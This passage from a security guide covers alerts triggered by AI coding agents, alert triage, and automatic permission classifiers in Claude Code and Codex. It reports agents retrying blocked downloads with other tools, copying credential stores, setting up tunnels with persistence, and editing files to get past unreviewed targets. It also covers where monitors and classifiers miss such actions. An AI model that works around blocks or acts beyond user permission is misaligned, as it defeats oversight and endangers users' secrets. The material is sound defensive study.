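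An agent is more likely to try another way to finish the task, as it does after other failed commands, so a single missing allowlist entry can produce a string of refused connections. Each refusal should include the reason so that the agent doesn't have to guess. The job should end after a small number of refusals, or immediately if it reads `Runner.Worker` memory. It should then notify a named owner and not restart automatically, since a restart would give the same code another attempt.

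StepSecurity advises teams to investigate each refused connection as a possible sign that the runner was compromised. If the connection was legitimate, the allowlist needs a new entry. If it was malicious, the runner was compromised, and the team should replace every secret the job could use, because the malicious code had already run by the time the firewall blocked its connection.

Ending a job can also do harm, and how much depends on what the job was doing. If a false alarm ends Dana's test job, she loses a few minutes and has to run it again. If it ends a release job, some packages could be published and others not. The team should therefore build and check everything in one job and publish in another. GitHub can withhold the publishing job's credentials until a named person approves the job, and that person can first review any new programs and hosts from the build job.

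## Endpoint alerts caused by agents and administrative tools

On a CI runner, a defender can compare each process launch with the job's workflow file and earlier runs. A developer's laptop has no such file, so its endpoint monitor depends mostly on general detection rules, many of which predate coding agents. A typical rule flags something that intruders do but ordinary users rarely did, such as reading saved passwords with a script. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines how these rules perform now that agents do some of the same things.

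### A week of rule hits at Sophos

Sophos, which sells endpoint monitors, searched seven days of records from Windows machines in June 2026 for rule hits on processes descended from coding agents. It grouped the hits by *tactic*, the purpose a step serves in an attack, mostly using the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It counted unique machines rather than hits, so a machine where an agent kept repeating one blocked command shouldn't outweigh the others.

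Some of the rules block an action, while others silently record it:

| Blocking rules | Share of hits | Silent rules | Share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Evading defences | 38.5% |
| Execution | 28.8% | Command and control (communication with a compromised machine) | 34.0% |
| "Disrupt" | 4.1% | Execution | 11.1% |
| All others | 10.9% | All others | 16.4% |

Sophos's own category, "Disrupt", covers machines where an extra layer of protection stopped an agent from running a program with a low reputation score. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious. Agents may trigger this protection often because a program they have just compiled has no reputation yet.

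The credential rule that fired most often, accounting for 42.6% of the hits in its category, detects a process decrypting a browser's saved credentials. Windows has a built-in service that decrypts them for programs running under the user's account. Sophos traced one example to GStack, a popular pack of skills (instructions and helper programs that extend an agent). GStack's `/browse` skill lets an agent operate a browser. Claude Code started the skill from bash, and the skill started Node.js and then PowerShell, which decrypted the browser data.

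Sophos considers this activity almost certainly harmless but still thinks the rule should have fired. The developer presumably wanted the agent to use websites where they were already logged in. But anyone who has the decrypted data may be able to access those accounts, and an agent that browses the web may read pages that contain planted instructions.

In another session, Claude Code closed the browser's processes and ran a Python script that accessed the browser's credential stores. The same process tree included a command that lists the entries in Windows' credential store. Sophos says this command alone would be enough to get one of its analysts on a call. The user had started the agent with permission prompts turned off, so perhaps nobody saw either command before it ran.

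Codex triggered two rules while trying to install Python. It first ran certutil, a Windows certificate manager that can also download files, and Sophos's monitor blocked it. A second later, Codex tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes later, after several more variations, it switched to bitsadmin, which manages background file transfers, and another rule blocked that. The download address was Python's official website each time. Switching tools after a block used to suggest a person at the keyboard, but agents now do it routinely.

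In the last example, Cursor used a PowerShell script to write a file into the Windows startup folder, which holds programs that run at every login. The monitor blocked the write. The filename referred to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos didn't have the file's contents and couldn't confirm its purpose.

Sophos has already tightened a rule, more than five years old, that looks for an odd way of formatting text in PowerShell. Attackers used this formatting as a mild disguise, but agents happen to write similar PowerShell. Losing a few of these alerts does little harm because the formatting was only ever indirect evidence of an attack. Losing alerts about credential access would matter more, because credentials are often what an attacker wants.

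### What the percentages can't show

The 56.2% is a share of the blocking hits beneath agents. Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents or how many launches there were in total, so nobody can calculate from its data how often an agent triggers a rule. A hundred affected machines would produce the same chart whether 200 machines ran agents or 20,000 did. Sophos calls the change in its customers' alerts "not large yet" but gives no figure.

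The mix also depends on which rules Sophos has set to block. Credential access makes up more than half of the blocking hits but less than a tenth of the silent ones, so the data doesn't show that most suspicious agent activity involves credentials. The data also doesn't give a false positive rate, because Sophos discusses selected examples and doesn't report a verdict for every hit. Sophos calls the data a first pass.

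*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) covers roughly 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, Fishbein's company, which sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of the alerts, or 0.43%, involved AI tools. Intezer classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02% (about 15 alerts) as real attacks. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies, and none came from an organisation's own agent.

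Intezer benefits from the idea that most alerts are noise, and any attack it failed to recognise would be among the 94.1%. The middle category is still useful, because it contains launches that are neither attacks nor harmless. In one, an agent that needed a single access token copied the Mac's entire keychain, the system's store of passwords and keys, into a temporary file. In another, an AI code editor opened a connection that exposed the user's machine to the public internet.

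### Telling an administrator's job from an agent's command

Certutil, bitsadmin and PowerShell are *dual-use tools*, legitimate system or administrative programs that attackers also use. The program file is genuine whoever runs it, and blocking the tool outright would stop administrators from doing their work.

In a constructed example, an administrator named Priya has scheduled a job that uses bitsadmin to fetch a printer driver every Sunday at 02:00. Dana's agent uses bitsadmin on a Windows laptop to fetch Python. A defender can compare four things:

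| Evidence | Priya's job | Dana's agent | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The company's management account | Dana's own account | The management account on a machine it doesn't manage |
| Origin | The system's scheduler, with the same task on many machines | A shell beneath the agent | A document viewer or an unexplained remote login |
| Time | Sunday at 02:00 | Shortly after a response from the model | A time with no scheduled job and no agent session |
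| Change record | A ticket that lists the command, machines and time | No ticket, but a prompt and perhaps an approval in the agent's log | Neither a ticket nor a prompt |

The account a process runs under is weak evidence of who launched it when agents are in use, because an agent normally runs under its user's account. Fishbein points out that suspicious activity a user didn't know about used to suggest that someone had taken over the machine. Now the user's agent may have caused it.

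Origin is harder to establish when the ancestry stops at a scheduler or a management service. For a scheduled job, the defender also has to check who created the task and when, because a task that an agent wrote last month could otherwise pass for one of Priya's. For a remote job, the management service's log should record who submitted it and from which machine.

The change record is usually the best evidence of the four, because someone wrote it before there was an alert to explain. But it has to be specific, since a ticket for "Sunday maintenance" would fit almost any command that ran that day.

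Priya may use a coding agent too. Its launches would come from a powerful account and have a known agent as their ancestor, but they could still be mistakes or the result of planted instructions. Her ticket should mention the agent and list what it is allowed to change, so that a defender can compare the launches with the plan.

### Exempting everything beneath an agent

When a rule fires too often on agents, the quickest fix is to exempt every descendant of a trusted process. In Sophos's examples, this would have removed all the blocks, including the one on the unexplained startup file. It would hide harmful launches along with harmless ones, as with Dana's second tree.

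The exception is also weak if it identifies the agent by name. Help Net Security's *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (2026) reports on 38 incidents that Sophos confirmed in the year to 29 June 2026. In 30 of them, attackers impersonated AI software, and Claude was the name they used most often. One fake program was a repackaged `claude.exe` that loaded malware. A name-based exception would have covered it, so any exception for an agent should at least require the vendor's valid signature and the expected path.

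Matching on names is less of a problem in a rule that raises an alert's priority, where a mistaken match wastes a few minutes of someone's time, than in an exception, where it can hide an attack.

Exempting a machine is often safer than exempting a parent process. Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* documents a medium-severity rule that fires whenever an agent starts with its permission prompts turned off. Elastic suggests limiting exceptions to particular machines or user groups. A team could exempt isolated test machines without network access, where the setting does little harm, and keep the alert on Dana's laptop. Removing the rule altogether would be a mistake, because agents running without prompts were the main genuine risk in Fishbein's data as well as the largest source of false positives.

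### Exempting one exact pattern

A few repeated commands can produce most of a rule's noise. A single detection at one of Intezer's customers accounted for 55% of all the alerts in the study with a "critical" verdict. A coding agent triggered it by using a Windows program for unpacking files while setting up a shell.

Elastic's *Execution via OpenClaw Agent* rule shows how such an exception can develop. OpenClaw is a personal AI agent that runs in Node.js, and the rule fires when it starts a shell, an interpreter or one of several dual-use tools. Much of the noise came from commands that list neighbouring devices on the local network. Version 2 exempts four complete command lines, covering two of these commands with two possible shell paths each. According to a note in an unofficial copy of Elastic's rules, this dealt with 99% of the noise. The rule still matches so much ordinary work that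 Elastic labels it "Noise: High".

Version 4 lists five command strings and exempts any launch that has one of them as an argument. The new exception works whatever the shell's path is, so it needs less upkeep, but it no longer checks the rest of the command line, which makes it broader than the list suggests. A defender who adapts it should also require a particular shell and the complete list of arguments.

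Matching a command's exact arguments only helps if they determine what the command does. GStack's PowerShell command receives the encrypted data from another process, so its arguments are the same whatever it decrypts. An exception for that command would apply to every secret the user's account can decrypt. A company that wants the `/browse` skill should run it in a separate virtual machine with test accounts, and exempt that machine.

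Keychain access is a better candidate for an exception. Claude Code reads its own access token from the keychain, which Elastic notes is documented behaviour. An exception can name that one item and require the agent reading it to be signed by Anthropic. An agent that copies the entire keychain would still trigger the rule.

### Keeping the alert but lowering its priority

The remaining option is to leave the rule unchanged and show its alerts less prominently, or not at all. Elastic's *building block* rules, described in *About building block rules*, record alerts but hide them from the normal list. Analysts can display these alerts when needed, and other rules can search them for combinations.

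One building block rule records the child processes of AI agents. Elastic says these include routine commands such as `git status`, and recommends using the alerts to check process ancestry and timing until something more serious appears, such as access to secrets, a tunnel or a program that survives a restart. Dana's first process tree might produce several of these hidden alerts, but nobody would have to read them unless her laptop triggered another rule.

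This treatment would also suit rules about compilers. Agents that fix software routinely compile code, though Elastic's *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables* describes compilation by an agent acting on its own as unusual, which may be true in an office. But alerts from Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* should stay visible, because agents seldom need to read the credential files and SSH keys it covers.

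Lowering an alert's priority keeps the evidence, unlike adding an exception, but analysts may still not look at the alert. Fuchs (2026) reports in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. If the security team never reaches its low-priority alerts, they work much like exceptions until someone investigates an attack afterwards. A defender can partly fix this by reviewing a small random sample of these alerts each week and raising the priority when several different ones come from the same agent.

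### The tunnel of 23 July 2026

Elastic has published a case involving several such alerts. On 23 July 2026, two separate searches led its analysts to the same developer's Mac. One started from a domain with a poor reputation that a descendant process of Claude Code had contacted, and the other from a group of endpoint alerts.

The machine had been generating many alerts for three days. On 20 July, the monitor flagged VPN programs as malicious files. On 21 July, a Python script in a temporary folder contacted an outside server, apparently to retrieve analytics data. On 22 July, the number of hidden alerts about agents' child processes rose sharply.

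The activity on 23 July mainly involved *tunnels*. A tunnel program on a laptop opens an outbound connection to a provider, which publishes a web address and passes visitors' requests back through that connection. Outsiders can then reach a program on the laptop even though the firewall blocks incoming connections. Developers use tunnels to show unfinished websites to colleagues, and attackers use them to get back into a machine.

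Claude Code was running with options that reduce permission prompts. A shell running under it repeatedly requested a login page at a temporary address from a free tunnel provider. Once the page responded, the shell sent a user name and password and retrieved a spending summary. The session also started `cloudflared`, Cloudflare's tunnel program, and the monitor flagged a copy of ngrok, another tunnel program, in the project folder.

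Processes in the session then installed several LaunchAgents. Elastic's *Persistence via Suspicious Launch Agent or Launch Daemon* explains that macOS uses LaunchAgents to start programs when a user logs in. The names of the installed LaunchAgents suggested a server, several tunnels and a watchdog. The watchdog was set to run every 60 seconds, and the session also checked that the public login page still responded.

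Most of the evidence fits two accounts of what happened:

| Evidence | A developer publishes a private dashboard | Someone sets up lasting access |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests to the login page | The script waits for the dashboard to start | Malware checks in with its controller |
| A password sent to a temporary address | The developer tests the dashboard's login | Someone uses a stolen password |
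| A summary of spending | This is what the dashboard displays | Business data is leaving the company |
| Several tunnel programs | The agent tries alternatives until one works | The intruder has backup routes |
| LaunchAgents and a watchdog | The dashboard survives a restart | The intruder's access survives a restart |
| A search for running processes | The agent checks that its services are running | The intruder looks for security software |

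The script also contained status messages in Cyrillic, including the word for "check". These are just as consistent with a developer who writes in Cyrillic as with the foreign attacker an analyst might suspect.

The dashboard explanation seems more likely. The LaunchAgents for the server, the tunnels and the watchdog have similar names, and commands in the session repeatedly tested the login page that it appeared to have published. This evidence isn't conclusive, and Elastic does not settle on either explanation. An intruder could also have chosen similar names, and planted instructions could have led the agent to publish a real dashboard.

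Three other records could help settle it. The agent's log might contain the developer's request, if the company had turned on prompt recording. The dashboard's log would show whether anyone else had logged in through the tunnel. The arguments to `cloudflared` would identify the local port it published, but the monitor didn't capture them.

Part of the response is the same whether or not the activity was malicious. The password appeared in the process arguments, so the monitor recorded it too, and anyone who found the temporary address could try to log in. The defender should close the tunnels, change the password and disable the LaunchAgents until someone with authority approves them. Elastic also advises treating this combination as high severity, even when it looks like a developer's improvised tool.

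### What later tuning would have changed

No single rule covered the whole sequence. Elastic's rule for alerts beneath an agent is meant to help in such cases. The February version needed only one alert. By 25 November, the rule required two different detections beneath the same agent process (Elastic, 2026), so a single false alarm about Dana's compiler would no longer become critical. It also excluded nine rules by name, up from four.

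The change could also make the combined rule miss activity like that on this Mac. It excludes *Persistence via GenAI Tool*, which fired on the LaunchAgents in July, so that alert wouldn't count towards the two. The alerts about unusual network connections probably wouldn't count either, because they appear to come from Elastic's central rules, and the combined rule counts only alerts from the endpoint monitor. Of the alerts Elastic names for that day, this might leave only the one about ngrok. The combined rule also looks back just nine minutes, while the activity on this Mac had built up over several days.

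The persistence rule still raises its own alert, so the defender should make sure someone sees it. A more general rule, described in Elastic's *Launch Service Creation and Immediate Loading* (2020), gives a new LaunchAgent low severity and a risk score of only 21, because trusted applications install them too. The defender should set a higher priority for a LaunchAgent that an AI agent installs. A second search could run once a day and group all alerts, including hidden ones, from each machine that has an AI agent. It would be too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it could connect alerts that are hours apart.

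### An order for triage

The order of the questions matters because some of them can wait and others can't. For an alert on a machine with an agent, a defender could proceed as follows:

1. Check whether the monitor blocked the action. If the action succeeded and exposed a secret or opened a tunnel, save the records, then replace the secret or close the tunnel before doing anything else.
2. Find out what started the process. Follow the ancestry to an agent, an administrator's job or something else, and verify the program's signature and path. An unknown script may itself be an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a Windows tool that looks for these by combining weak signs such as running processes, open connections and recent domain lookups.
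3. Identify the effect. Note whether the process read credentials, exposed the machine to outsiders, installed something that survives a restart, or downloaded and ran code. If it did none of these, the alert may only be useful as context for others.
4. Rebuild the session. Include the days before the alert, and anything that the scheduler or a LaunchAgent started afterwards.
5. Look for a reason that someone recorded before the alert, such as a prompt, an approval or a change ticket. Ask the developer after that, because a person who never saw the command may simply agree with a plausible explanation.
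6. Write down the best harmless explanation and the best harmful one, and look for a record that would fit only one of them.
7. Choose an ending and give the reason for it.

An *exception* is appropriate if the launch is harmless, will happen again and has a pattern narrow enough to describe. If a harmless launch is unlikely to recur, the defender can close the alert without changing the rule.

An *incident* can happen without an intruder. If an agent exposes company secrets by mistake, someone still has to replace them and find out who could have read them.

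The alert is *undetermined* if both explanations survive the sixth step and nobody can get the missing record. Applied to the cases above, the procedure might end like this:

| Alert | What decides it | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code reads its own token from the keychain | Documented behaviour that involves one named item | Exception for that item and the signed agent |
| An agent copies the whole keychain to read one token | The purpose was harmless, but the file exposed every secret | Incident |
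| Codex tries two dual-use tools to download Python | The address was genuine, and the monitor blocked every attempt | Closed without an exception, and the team gives the agent an approved way to install Python |
| Cursor writes to the startup folder | Nobody has the file's contents | Undetermined |
| The tunnel of 23 July | The exposure is certain, but its purpose isn't | Incident for the exposure, with the cause undetermined |

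An undetermined alert needs an owner, a list of the missing evidence and a date for a second review. The rule should stay unchanged in the meantime, since an exception would suppress the next similar alert, which might come with better records. In the Cursor case, the monitor could save a copy of any script that triggers the rule for the next analyst to read. The security team should also keep these alerts separate from its false positives, because counting them as harmless would raise the rule's measured false positive rate without evidence.

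## Letting a model judge each command

An analyst usually reads an alert after the command has run. A permission prompt appears before the command runs, when refusing it can still prevent the damage, but the prompt only helps if the user reads it. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode's design, and the rate had reached 97% by the company's August 2026 announcement.

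A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern routine commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines every request it receives and still approves about 99% of them. Users' other habits are better evidence of how careful they are. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they will object when a question seems worth the effort. But 62% have at some point switched prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar reactions among Codex users, some of whom give the agent full access while others approve commands they don't understand.

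### Which actions get a review

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) dates the launch of auto mode to 24 March 2026. Interactive terminal sessions on every plan now start in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

Many actions never reach auto mode's classifier. After applying the user's own rules, Claude Code approves most actions that only read, along with most edits to files inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which in practice means mostly shell commands and network requests. In Dana's session, this would work as follows:

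| Action | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
| The agent reads `dates.py` | Approves it without review |
| The agent corrects a line in `dates.py` | Approves it without review |
| The agent edits a file in the project's `.git` folder | Sends it to the classifier |
| The agent runs `pytest test_dates.py`, which a narrow rule allows | Approves it under the rule |
| The agent runs `pip install example-dates` | Sends it to the classifier |
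| pip starts gcc or curl | Nothing, because it reviews only what the agent asks to do |

Letting edits skip the classifier saves a lot of waiting, and a developer can review and reverse them through version control. But some edits can do harm before anyone reviews them, so Claude Code sends changes to certain protected files to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. These files include git's settings, shell startup scripts and the agent's own configuration.

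This protection would apply if the agent itself edited the project's git address. In the attacks that AgentSpy missed, a script made that change, and the classifier would have received only the command that started the script.

### What the classifier receives

For each action, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's earlier commands and edits, and the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and all output from its commands and file reads.

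Removing the explanations prevents the agent from arguing for a bad command. Removing the results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. A separate probe scans the results for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the results made the classifier worse at recognising overreach. Given only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

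The classifier therefore lacks some context it needs. Suppose Dana's agent lists the jobs on a shared cluster and cancels one. The classifier receives the command with the job's name, but not the list the agent read, so it can't determine whose job it was.

Scripts cause a similar problem. The classifier can judge the text of a script that the agent wrote during the session, but usually not one that came with the project, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues. Those tests used GPT-5.6 Luna as auto mode's classifier, so Anthropic's own model might do better or worse.

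Claude Code now gives the classifier some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it runs `git status` and passes on the result.

A team can also describe its trusted repositories, storage and internal services in the classifier's settings. Anthropic doesn't let the classifier read these settings from the project folder, because a downloaded project could then relax the rules for itself. But the agent and the classifier both read `CLAUDE.md` from that folder, so a team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to its allow rules.

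### A fast answer, then a slower one

The classifier works in two stages. In the fast first stage, it gives a one-word answer, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the classifier receives the same input again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions never need this slower second stage, and when one does, the service can reuse most of its earlier processing of the input.

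Anthropic published error rates for both arrangements:

| Test set | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless calls, the reasoning stage allows about 810 that the fast stage would have blocked. But it also lets through about 39 more of the 1,000 data transfers and about five more of the 52 overreaching actions. Without the reasoning stage, auto mode would interrupt so often that many users would probably switch it off.

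The 17% is the most relevant figure for mistakes and overreach, but it comes from only 52 actions, so each one accounts for nearly two percentage points. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 calls behind the 0.4% were reads and edits that skip the classifier. If many were, the false positive rate among the calls it judged would be higher.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user wanted the action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change). The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the commit history on the server.

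The current rules are stricter about consent. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" permits a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few blocks, such as the one on sending confidential data outside the company, apply whatever the user says.

The user can also forbid actions in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier treats this as a reason to block, but the message may disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. A deny rule is safer for anything the agent must never do.

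### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, usually as the name of a rule, and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Teams can't change these limits.

An unattended run has no user to ask. In its original design post, Anthropic said Claude Code would end the process at this point. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

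### The tester study

The strongest evidence in Anthropic's August announcement for replacing manual approval comes from 1,053 paid testers whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded the tester's answer.

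The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

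The testers weren't working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them. Dana might look harder at a command that could delete her project. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and these testers still approved most of the commands. The gap is so large that Dana could be several times better than the average tester and still miss more than the classifier.

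The study doesn't report how many harmless commands either side blocked. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier that judges mainly from the command's text. The classifier had much more trouble with the real overreaching actions, where the danger depended on what the user had meant.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, a model found an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that did damage on the scale of deleting production data. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

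To test the classifier on attacks, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context. Some of the attacks came from a set Anthropic never had access to, so the improvement wasn't limited to known examples.

### AmPermBench

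Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, got far worse results from auto mode. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old git branches, cancelling cluster jobs, restarting services and clearing out stored files. Each request covers some items but not similar ones nearby, which the agent must leave alone. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

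The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a container with simulated tools, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Ji and colleagues checked each one against a fixed list of permitted targets:

| Actions | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, allowed | Harmless, blocked | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 89 | 22 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
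| The 160 the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 47 | 22 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 0 | 51 | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%, a gain of four tasks out of 128.

Ji and colleagues emphasise the file edits. The agent often couldn't find the expected command for a task, so it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items instead. That file was inside the project, so auto mode approved the edit without review. Part of this problem comes from the test setup, since on a real cluster, editing a local list usually wouldn't cancel anyone's job. But some teams keep files in their projects that control live systems, and editing one can have the same effect as running a command. Teams can add an ask rule for edits to these files, or require a person to approve a change before it goes live.

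But the edits explain only a small part of the gap. Excluding them lowers the false negative rate from 81.0% to 70.3%, still far above Anthropic's 17%.

Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic collected its 52 actions from ordinary work, while Ji and colleagues designed theirs to be difficult. The classifier couldn't see the lists that the agent had read, so it often couldn't tell the right job from a neighbouring one. It missed 94.4% of harmful actions when the request named one target and 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Ji and colleagues suggest that the classifier relies on signs of a large operation and doesn't check whether the user permitted each target. They caution that the mix of tasks also contributed to the difference between the two rates.

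The two groups also labelled actions differently. Anthropic's set contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it may be missing wrong cancellations that looked routine. AmPermBench counts every action on an unlisted target as harmful, whether or not anyone would have noticed it.

Some of the false positives may also reflect a difference in labelling. In one kind of request, the user writes only that a stale job "could use attention", and AmPermBench treats this as permission to cancel the job. Under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should be cautious about vague requests, so AmPermBench would count a block that follows those rules as an error. Retries also added to the count, because the agent sometimes repeated a blocked restart one service at a time.

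Errors by the judge, another Claude model, matter much less. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six labels would only lower the overall false negative rate to 79.6%.

*Ajar* (2026), another comparison of agent defences, shows how much a test's wording can affect its results. Auto mode blocked some proposed actions when the testers put them in the agent's standing instructions, but allowed every action when they put the same instruction in the user's message. This is roughly what the classifier should do when it treats the user's message as consent. A test in which the user asks for the dangerous action therefore measures something different from one in which the agent chooses it.

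Ji and colleagues tested auto mode as it was in April. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model and many of the rules, so their 81.0% isn't a sound estimate for Dana's laptop. It is still a good warning for teams whose agents work on shared clusters or cloud accounts. These teams should give the agent credentials that cover only the user's own resources, so that a wrong guess fails even if the classifier allows it.

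### Automatic review in Codex

Codex relies on its sandbox for most decisions. Commands that stay within the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to go outside it, for example to reach the network or write to another folder, it must ask. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a separate Codex agent can answer these requests instead of the user. The reviewer has the same kind of job as Anthropic's classifier but receives different information:

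| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a review | Most shell commands and network requests | Requests to leave the sandbox and some uses of external tools |
| The agent's messages to the user | Removed | Included |
| Results of earlier commands | Removed | Included where relevant |
| Further checks by the reviewer | Git status and a few other facts | Any read-only check, though it rarely makes one |
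| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| When the agent reaches the limit | Returns to prompts if a user is present | Stops work on the current request |

Codex's reviewer could check the job list to see who owns each job, which Anthropic's classifier can't do. But text that an attacker plants in a command's output may reach the reviewer as well as the agent. OpenAI's published tests don't compare the two designs directly, so it isn't clear which design's weakness is more serious.

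Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The seven denials are 1% of the reviewed requests but only 0.07% of all actions, so a defender comparing products needs to know which total a company used to calculate its denial rate.

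The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. The other 0.9% are false positives only if the staff were right to approve them, and people often approve requests without reading them.

The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions in OpenAI's synthetic examples. Among attacks using planted instructions, it missed 0.7% of those that ran remote code or sent data out. That rate rose to 9.8% when the test also included deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. Anthropic's 17% miss rate came from real sessions, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 9.7%.

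Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare auto mode directly with Codex. The company made 720 attempts to hijack each setup with planted instructions. None succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83% succeeded with automatic review and 19.03% with full access.

The auto mode result is weak evidence about the classifier, which had almost nothing to stop. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same Claude models without it. The Codex figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps, since the success rate fell by more than two thirds. The test covered only one browser setup, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic has solved the problem.

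OpenAI advises teams to fix the sandbox first if the reviewer gets too many routine requests. If the tests need a scratch folder, for example, the team can make that folder writable.

### What a false block costs

An agent can usually recover from a false block by trying something else. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denials. Such a block might delay a developer at the keyboard by a few seconds and perhaps go unnoticed.

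The agent's ability to retry also makes false negatives more harmful. Suppose a classifier misses 17% of attempts at a harmful action, and each attempt is independent. If the agent tries three versions, at least one will get through 43% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because real attempts resemble each other. Because retries add risk, both products limit repeated blocks and tell the agent not to pursue the same result by another route.

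The block limits also make the false positive rate important in a long session. At 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before it reached 20 false blocks. At the fast stage's 8.5%, it would take about 235 calls, and at the 31.9% from AmPermBench, about 63. False blocks also tend to come in groups. If a company's storage service isn't on the list of trusted destinations, the classifier may block every upload to it, and the agent could reach three blocks in a row within a minute. Adding the service to the list fixes this.

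A false block is more disruptive when it reaches a person. Dana has to stop what she is doing, read the command and decide whether to let the agent retry. If most of the blocks she sees are wrong, she will learn to overrule them, and the classifier will end up with the same problem as the prompts it replaced. Codex limits the damage by applying an override to one retry of the exact action, which the reviewer checks again.

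In an unattended job, the harm from a blocked action depends on what the action was for. Suppose an agent runs Dana's tests every night and uploads a report to the company's storage. If the classifier blocks the upload, the agent may finish without an obvious error, and the team may not notice the missing report for days. The job should check that the report arrived and fail if it didn't. Claude Code can run a hook after each denial, and the team can use it to record the blocked command and end the job after a few denials.

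A false negative in the same job is worse, because nobody is there to notice the damage, so loosening the classifier to avoid failed runs would be a mistake. The team can reduce both problems by listing the few destinations the job needs and giving it credentials that work only for those destinations.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An ask rule forces a prompt for such a command even in auto mode, though a hook is more reliable because it can check the command's full text. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so another terminal prompt is a weak safeguard for a production release. A stronger safeguard is to withhold the release credentials until someone approves the job, as GitHub allows.

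## Measuring false alarms and missed attacks

Withholding credentials limits the damage when a rule or classifier misses a harmful launch, but the team still doesn't know how often that happens. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 17% of overreaching ones. To predict how many of its alerts will be worth reading, a security team needs both of these rates and the *base rate*, the share of all launches that are harmful.

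### From error rates to precision

Three measures summarise how well a monitor separates harmful launches from harmless ones:

```
false positive rate = harmless launches flagged / all harmless launches
recall              = harmful launches flagged  / all harmful launches
precision           = harmful launches flagged  / all launches flagged
```

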